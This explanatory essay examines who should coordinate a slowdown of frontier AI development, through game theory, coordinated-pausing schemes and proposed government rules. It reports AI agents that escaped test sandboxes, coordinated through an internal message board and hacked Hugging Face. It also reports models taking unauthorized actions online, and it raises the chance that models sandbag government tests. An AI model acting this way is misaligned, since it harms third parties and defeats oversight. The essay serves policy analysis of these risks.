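# Who Should Coordinate a Slowdown of AI Development: Companies, Governments and the Record of Other Industries

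## What a coordinated slowdown is and why companies will not slow down alone

In a coordinated slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) development, several developers follow shared terms to reduce the rate at which their models become more capable. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others). Supporters want time for safety work to catch up, above all for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. During 2026 the heads of these companies publicly came to support the idea, but said that none of them could carry it out alone. This raises the question of who should coordinate a slowdown by setting its terms, checking compliance and responding to violations. The coordinator could be the companies themselves, a national government, several governments acting together,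 or companies backed by a government, though some critics want no coordinator.

### Forms a slowdown can take

The mildest form of slowdown is a longer gap between releases, in which a company finishes a model and waits before selling access. Such a promise is easy to check from outside, but the company's own researchers may go on using the model in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it publicly because, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the company thought it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. A month earlier Anthropic had polled 130 of its research staff about the same model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated their output at about four times what it would have been without any AI, but cautions that the true gain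 was probably somewhat lower. Even if the gain was much smaller, the model was speeding up work on its successors while the public could not use it.

A cap on computing power for research restricts more of a company's internal work. Frontier research needs very large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a narrow supply chain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on the subject in a personal capacity, sees this as a source of considerable leverage. But a cap on chips doesn't stop companies from developing better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could reliably verify a restriction on algorithmic research.

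Developers could also limit how far they let AI do AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that builds their more capable successors. Worried about this, employees of several frontier developers asked the US government in a July 2026 open letter to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Such a limit would address the source of the acceleration directly, but it is hard to define which work it should cover. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, so a strict rule would stop ordinary engineering along with the research.

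Under a pause triggered by test results, a developer sets in advance which result will stop the work and which safeguards will let it resume. OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, contains such a commitment. Carlsmith prefers this structure to a single long pause because the standards apply again at each new level of capability and because it includes a way to authorize further work. A full pause stops all training of models above some threshold. It is the simplest form to describe, but Anthropic points out that someone still has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

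Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. Withholding a model reduces misuse by customers but does little about harm the model causes inside the company while the company is still testing it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI both extended testing before any release and slowed the model's development.

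### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's three steps

The first prominent call for a pause came in March 2023, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. According to Fortune (2023), the letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be verifiable, but did not explain how, and that governments should impose one if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, but no company paused.

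There are two explanations for that failure. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian six months later that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the proposal made little sense at the time. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so nobody could have used the extra time to learn much about aligning dangerous ones. That objection no longer applies because models have improved, but the competition Tegmark described remains and has probably grown with the money at stake.

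Anthropic returned to the subject on June 4, 2026, when the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the company, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The paper reported that the length of task an AI model could reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It also said that if there were systems for verifying that developers everywhere had slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier did the same. The offer depended on rivals and on means of verification that did not yet exist, and "expect" is weaker than a pledge. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not believe it was a genuine call to slow down. He put the chance of any slowdown at zero, citing Musk as the reason. Others noted that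 Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before the paper was published.

An incident at OpenAI changed the debate in July. The company was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability, using many copies of the models as agents that were meant to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used an internal software store as a message board, found a way onto the internet and, when they were stuck on tasks that in some cases may have had no solution, looked for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and data for AI developers. Outside investigators from Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risk, examined the agents' records for July 7 to 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,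 reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI detected the activity only on July 19 and disclosed its part two days later, in a statement covered in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. The model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so a rule that only delayed releases, like the one Musk had in mind, would not have prevented the incident.

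Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of that type stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had taken the position that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the start of September, Anthropic had also disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

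Amodei published his essay on September 12. He gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. Within six to twelve months, he feared, such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. By "pacing" he means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, so that companies have time to make each model safe and outsiders have time to confirm it. He does not mean a halt to training. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

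1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and that each side can verify compliance.

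The endorsements came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, followed at 7 p.m. but said the details needed work. Altman added that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Berkowitz doubted whether the four men agreed on what "slow" meant. Musk's remark about research supports that doubt, because he had endorsed a plan to slow the improvement of models while predicting that the research behind that improvement would continue at the same speed.

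### Why one company's restraint falls short

If OpenAI and Anthropic could each pause in August, why do they need a coordinator? David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, raised a version of this question on the night of the endorsements, when he dared the two companies to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the plan was either an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies instead of the public.

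The challenge has some merit, but the August pauses lasted weeks, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Carlsmith's account of individual restraint shows why this difference matters. A company that is ahead of its rivals can "burn a lead" by working on safety while they catch up, which gains it only as much time as it was ahead. If it holds back any longer, it drops out of the race, and the remaining companies continue to create the risk that worried it. A company may still choose to drop out, for instance because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe, or because it wants to devote its resources to safety research that everyone can use. Anthropic itself judged in June that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front.

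Restraint also costs companies money, even before any of them drops out. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A rival that skips the monitoring can put that computing power into its products. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes companies that wanted to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a more capable model. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, calls the pauses a good first step but asks for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

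This is a collective action problem. Every member of a group would be better off if all of them held back, but each has reason to carry on, either to free-ride on the others' restraint or because it fears they will not hold back. Both motives lead to a race, so they are hard to tell apart from outside, but they call for different remedies. Game theory helps to distinguish them.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

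Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the usual explanation for why companies will not slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The essay *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose building an arsenal uses 1 unit of a country's resources, and an armed country can take 2 units from an unarmed one. A country that builds alone gains 1, and the unarmed country loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each loses the 1 unit it spent. Each country therefore builds, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

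In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will join in, and the hare otherwise. Cooperation is therefore stable once both expect it, but so is hunting hares alone if both expect that.

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be a stag hunt. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the reasoning also applies to two companies. One side believes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is going to rush, that side should rush too, because winning means a lower risk and a better world afterwards. But if neither side rushes, the risk falls to, say, 10%. If one side then rushes while its rival holds back, it raises that risk by 40 percentage points, and winning may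 not be worth that.

Whether it is depends on how much each side values the possible outcomes. Carlsmith does not assign values, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each side values extinction at 0, a world order shaped by itself at 1, one shaped by its rival at 0.2, and a shared order at 0.6, halfway between 1 and 0.2. If both rush, each has an equal chance of winning. The game looks the same from either side.

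| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side slows** | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| **Own side rushes** | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Each figure is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of what follows. If both sides slow, each gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If only one slows, it gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the side that rushes gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. If both rush, each gets 0.29, the average of winning (0.50) and losing (0.08). This is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching its rival, whether the rival slows or rushes.

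The margin is small, though. Joint slowing is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared order, so if that value falls from 0.6 to below about 0.56, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A company that cares a little more about winning, or trusts its rival a little less with a share of the future, would value the shared order below that threshold. Confidence in one's own safety work has the same effect. Even at 0.6, a developer that puts the risk from its own rush at 45% instead of 50% expects 0.55 from rushing alone, compared with 0.54 from joint slowing. Frontier developers tend to think well of their own safety work, so this is perhaps the more realistic danger. If the shared order is worth less than about 0.32, both sides would even prefer an open race to a joint slowdown, so neither would have a reason to negotiate one.

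*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes a race between states as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. It assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and argues that a race would then raise the risks of great power war and of losing control of the technology, and would undermine liberal democracy. The result depends heavily on the players believing in the danger, and Carlsmith concedes that some may not. In the illustration, a player who sees no risk of extinction gets 1 from rushing alone and 0.6 from either a joint slowdown or an open race, so that player will rush whatever the rival does and has no reason to sign an agreement. Carlsmith therefore does not claim that the real incentives favour slowing down, only that people should not assume the worst game, because in a stag hunt expecting the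 rival to defect can cause the rival to do so.

### What the two games ask of a coordinator

In a stag hunt, the players already want to slow down if the others do. A coordinator therefore has to settle a common trigger and a common start, and give each player good evidence that the rest are complying, but it does not have to punish anyone. The evidence has to be strong. With the values in the table, slowing is the better choice only for a side that is at least 84% confident that its rival will slow too, because slowing alone is so much worse than racing. Regular reports from inside a rival's laboratory might produce that much confidence, but a promise on social media is unlikely to.

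Better information does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer will rush even if it is certain that its rival has slowed. The coordinator therefore needs penalties. Suppose that the shared order is worth 0.4, so that joint slowing yields 0.36. Rushing while the rival slows yields 0.50, so the penalty for rushing must exceed 0.14 before slowing becomes the best reply to a rival who slows. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each developer still needs assurance that the other will slow. Only a penalty above 0.21 makes slowing the better choice even against a rival who rushes. An industry body can publish a breach or expel a member, but an order to stop training, or fines large enough to matter to a company valued at close to a trillion dollars, almost certainly require a state.

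A coordinator can also change the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation* (2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation between AI developers more likely. Four correspond to cells of the table: a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a developer that cooperates alone, a small advantage for one that defects alone, and a large shared loss if all defect. The fifth is trust, which corresponds to the 84% confidence a developer needs before slowing down. If a developer that slowed alone received 0.2 instead of 0.08, for instance because the others had to share their safety findings and some of their profits with it, the confidence it needed would fall to about 69%.

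All of this assumes that the coordinator can reach every developer that matters, and Amodei accepts that it may not. He writes that a slowdown among democratic countries can last only as long as their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, mainly in China, because after that the projects that have not slowed down pull ahead. The group then faces the same limit as the single company did in August. An agreement among American companies could remove the pressure they put on one another, but how long it lasted would still depend on developers who had not signed it.

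## The case for developers agreeing among themselves

People who want the companies to coordinate a slowdown themselves point out that there are few of them. Berkowitz counted four big labs behind the September endorsements, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expects the others to have trouble catching up with two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. A group this small can reach an agreement without a treaty or an act of Congress. The companies are also the first to learn that a model is dangerous, because their staff test and use it before anyone outside can. They can then act within weeks, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

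Government may be unwilling to act. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private oversight body, Li Jia reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. President Trump dismissed the safety concerns as a hoax, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

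Some people who want government to act have asked the companies to go first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, was one of the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter to the US government. He added to his signature that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws similarly called on the frontier developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website.

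OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start cooperating on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, likewise saw no need to wait for a limited antitrust waiver that Anthropic had proposed. Both men were talking about cooperation on safety, though, and an agreement to limit how fast the companies improve their products may have a different legal status. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which argues that the most effective place to act may be inside the labs, also describes real worry there about antitrust scrutiny.

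### The race to the top

At least part of Amodei's theory of change requires no agreement between companies. In a "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it can still succeed commercially, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this happens in hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some practice it is known for, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

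OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators within hours, as the theory predicts. But a rival can copy an announcement without taking on the full burden. When OpenAI announced the details in November, the access was narrower than Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that Anthropic's example draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Because Amodei says the first still works from second place, though less powerfully, Mowshowitz doubts that leading is worth the acceleration it causes. Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly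 given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That shows some willingness to make sacrifices, but it does not settle whether the field would be moving more slowly without Anthropic near the front.

Rivals are less likely to follow a company's example on a slowdown than on publishing risk reports or admitting evaluators, which they can do without falling far behind. A company that slows down loses ground to its rivals. Recruits might admire the decision, but a rival could hire them with the revenue it gained. Amodei doesn't present setting an example as enough. His November essay proposes legislation, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

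### How a coordinated pause would work

The most detailed plan for an agreement between developers dates from 2023. In *Coordinated pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed that a failed safety test at one company should stop related work at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. **Test.** Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
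2. **Fail and pause.** When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones that customers already use, and holds back related research papers.
3. **Notify, so that others pause.** The developer, an auditor or an industry body alerts the other developers, which stop the same kinds of work on similar models.
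4. **Investigate.** The developer contains the model, for instance by cutting it off from outside networks. It then works out why the model failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. **Resume.** Work restarts once the model meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest a tougher and more varied set of tests than the one the model failed.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The difficulty is that the scheme does not define what counts as failing or which other models are "similar".

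The events of August 2026 show how much depends on the scheme's definitions. Under the scheme, OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability would have obliged Anthropic and Google to pause work on similar models, whereas Anthropic in fact judged that its own needed no pause. It is unclear whether Mythos, which Anthropic had also held back at first, would have counted as similar. Anthropic had released a safer version in June, according to Axios, so it could have argued that it had already finished the investigation and could continue. OpenAI could have argued the opposite, and without an agreed definition neither would have been clearly wrong.

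A pause also has to cover the right activities. If developers keep improving their algorithms while large training runs are paused, capabilities may jump when the runs resume. Safety research can have a similar effect, since some techniques that make a model better behaved also make it more useful. Alaga and Schuett therefore propose limiting the data and computing power available for research during a pause, though these limits would make the pause more burdensome and harder to check.

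Some also suspect that the leading developer would use the scheme to preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was calling for slower development while his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a leading developer could trigger pauses dishonestly to hold back competitors. They would make the tests transparent and protect whistleblowers, reasoning that several teams would have to take part in the deception and any member could expose it.

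The trigger also offers some protection, because the most capable model will often be the first to fail a test of dangerous capabilities, so the leader will often be the first to stop. If "similar" means nearly as capable, companies further behind can keep working and narrow the gap. A broader definition would stop them too and preserve the leader's advantage. But Alaga and Schuett warn that where different auditors test different companies, a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

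### From public pressure to a legal duty

The same five steps can rest on very different degrees of obligation. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | Who tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
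| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is closest to what happens now. Developers publish their test results, outsiders comment, and a bad result creates pressure to stop. This approach needs no contract and can adapt quickly. But a developer that runs its own tests can, intentionally or not, run them so that its models stay below the threshold, and the public may have lost interest by the time a pause becomes expensive. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions.

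In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with penalties for breaking it. They could also make pausing a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In many legal systems, though, a court is more likely to order a company to pay for a breach than to stop training, so a company with a very profitable model might break the agreement and pay, unless the penalty rises with its revenue. Cloud providers could help by committing in their contracts to cut off computing power during a pause, although this would not restrain a developer that owns its data centres.

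Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor the most promising version that companies might realistically accept. Each developer signs a separate agreement with the same auditor, which tests all of them against one standard and tells the others when a model fails. The developers don't need to talk to one another, which may ease the antitrust problem, and the auditor can check at least some of what they do during the pause. This gives each company better evidence that its rivals have stopped, which helps in a stag hunt, but it doesn't add the penalty for defecting that a prisoner's dilemma requires. Companies may also hesitate to give one organisation power over decisions worth billions of dollars.

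Some potential auditors already have access to the companies. METR began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices in the autumn, and staff from four outside organisations are due to work inside OpenAI. The companies would have to accept a duty to pause when a competitor's model fails for these people to become the scheme's auditors.

The fourth version is a law. Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually be subject to one, because only then would a democratically legitimate body take part in the decision. They see agreements between companies as a way to start before such a law exists.

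### Longer gaps between releases

A simpler proposal would space out releases without restricting training. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that developers agree on a minimum interval between frontier releases and gradually lengthen it. A frontier release would be the first public release of a model above an agreed level of capability or computing power, so minor updates would not count. The interval might grow by two weeks after each release until it reached a ceiling of 12 or 24 weeks. Developers would use the extra time for outside testing and review.

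Suppose a company now releases a frontier model every six weeks, the slow end of the range the post gives for current practice. If each gap is two weeks longer than the last, the next three gaps will be 8, 10 and 12 weeks. The company reaches a 12-week ceiling after 30 weeks, and from then on releases about four frontier models a year instead of nearly nine.

This approach is attractive because it requires little trust. Release dates are public, each step risks only a couple of weeks, and if one company breaks the agreement, the others can shorten their intervals again. A developer can therefore reasonably take the first step even if it is far from sure its rivals will follow.

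But a company that releases half as often may put twice the improvement into each release, since delaying releases doesn't stop its internal work. The agreement would give testers and customers more time with each model, and perhaps reduce the pressure to rush, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the research. To slow the research, it would need a matching limit on how soon developers can use new models internally.

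### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's August pause was unilateral, and it slowed capability work. The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. Its new monitoring rules can also trigger smaller pauses within the company. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, when an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

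OpenAI stopped again on September 20, also by its own decision, after a research model had gained limited internet access. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents of its own. In one, a contractor's test environment wrongly allowed internet access. In the other, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. By September the company had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Its pause may have overlapped with OpenAI's in August, but there is no sign that the companies coordinated them. Axios described the two at the time as publicly diverging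 on how to manage safety risks.

In November Anthropic went further, without an incident to prompt it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Staff who moved to security work in the meantime found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

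The pre-training delay is the clearest case of a leading company slowing its own capability work as a precaution, and it is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants only its rivals to slow. But METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a company stopped entirely for six weeks and then worked at double its former speed, it would catch up with its old pace in another six weeks.

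The 14-day wait is weaker still, since Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days in the same essay. If Anthropic began using a stronger model in its research every three months, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers with the older one for about 15% of the time. A 90-day wait would keep them almost a full generation behind. The difference between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does alone is roughly what one would expect from a company that fears falling behind its competitors. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that the heads of the two companies were still pointing separately to their own pauses on November 30.

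The companies' joint work has so far concerned standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped in September to launch it by early 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have. The companies are coordinating, but none of the body's reported functions would limit how fast they improve their models.

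### The companies outside the agreement

The case for self-coordination also requires more than three companies. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but SpaceXAI is not among the founders of the planned body. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter, but Zuckerberg makes the decision. Li reports that the body's founders do not expect to assess Meta's models in the first round but might once those models are capable enough.

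Chinese developers are the harder case. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about them was overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, and US export controls to keep advanced chips scarce there. They also thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. That last reason now looks weak. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* describes Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax as releasing models roughly every month and assumes that Chinese models are three to six months behind. The post expresses hope that Chinese companies would join a slowdown because a delay of a few weeks would hurt them less than the leader. But they could instead stay out and use those weeks to close the gap.

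The size of their lead limits how much time American companies can gain by agreeing to slow down. Suppose they are six months ahead and halve their rate of progress while Chinese developers continue at the old rate. The lead would last a year, but the American companies would make six months' worth of progress in that time, so the agreement would delay AI development by only six months. A full stop would cause the same delay but use up the lead in half the time. With a six-month lead, an agreement among American companies could not provide the extra year or two Amodei hopes for unless it also slowed Chinese developers who learn from American models, or tighter export controls widened the lead.

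## The case for national governments setting the pace

An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would leave out Meta, SpaceXAI and any company that reached the frontier later. A national law would cover them all, with or without their consent. Under its supporters' plan, the government would limit how fast developers may improve their models, officials or auditors would check compliance, and penalties would make violations unprofitable. Since every rival in the country would face the same limit, no company would lose ground to another by complying. The law would also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another.

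Such a law would provide both the assurance developers need in a stag hunt and the penalties they need in a prisoner's dilemma.

Carlsmith thinks a basic function of the state is to solve coordination problems that private actors will not solve by themselves. If a race between companies puts everyone's life at risk, he finds it natural to regulate the companies. He would make it illegal for a developer to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though fairly pessimistic about both.

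Karpf thinks it would be a mistake to let AI companies shape their own rules, even if their leaders mean well. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without similar enforcement, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal.

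These arguments don't depend on each other. Carlsmith's would hold even if every chief executive were sincere, because sincere companies still cannot be sure of their rivals, and Karpf's would apply even to a single company with no rivals. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, used both in October, when he blamed the profit motive and a "collective action problem" for the weakness of voluntary safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

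### Four rules a government could impose

The most specific proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. Its August 2026 post *How to pace the US frontier* describes four rules the US government could impose. The group would start with the simplest rule and move towards ones that work better but are harder to run.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only internally. To enforce it, the government could require developers to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. The companies would go on earning revenue, and auditors would only need to confirm that the chips were doing nothing else. Developers could still prepare for the restart by stockpiling training data, and their human researchers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The group therefore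 sees a pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to allow some training again.

The next rule would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with a few approved exceptions. A company that used the safety share for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Safety work would still produce some capability gains, which the group models as equal to another 5% of computing power, so the real allowance is closer to 10%.

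Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares, and the government would measure capabilities to see whether the shares needed to change. A developer could try to get around the rule by paying another company to generate training data, or by training on its customers' data. The group would ban both. A developer could also train its models to do badly on the government's tests to make progress look slower than it was, but auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks. The rule leaves little room for political abuse because the same percentages apply to everyone. An official might take a bribe to ignore a violation, but misreported computing power is easier to prove than bias in an assessor's judgement.

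Instead of dividing computing power, the government could forbid companies to use their newest models for AI research. The group suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company produced a stronger model every three months, its researchers would have to use one about three generations old. The rule would have the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is also when the group thinks the danger is greatest. People who doubt that this speed-up will happen have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to change little.

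To enforce the nine-month rule, auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research, which is hard to judge at a company where AI already writes most of the code. Companies would be tempted to relabel their work to fit the exemptions for safety research and testing, so the group would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to exploit. A hostile agency could also abuse its discretion by classifying one company's ordinary engineering as AI research while overlooking the same work at a competitor.

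The fourth rule would limit risk itself. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a ceiling. The group uses a ceiling of about 1% a month as an illustration. It supposes that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost all intellectual work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China, which comes to roughly 1% per company per month when shared among three companies.

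A monthly ceiling on risk needs a limit on the total as well, because the rule is meant to lengthen the period over which the risk accumulates. The arithmetic works for 18 months, when three companies each running a 1% risk a month would reach a combined risk of about 42%. Over 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total of about 60%, and the monthly figure would have to fall below 0.6% to keep the total near 40%.

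Unlike the cruder rule of fixed shares of computing power, a ceiling on risk rewards a company for withdrawing a model that misbehaves or for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But companies would press the assessors to call their models safe, and bias in an estimate would be hard to prove. The group accepts that this rule is the most vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. For a first law, fixed shares of computing power look like the better choice because they depend least on the good faith of the people applying them.

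The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so any national slowdown could gain roughly that much time.

### What Amodei asks of Congress

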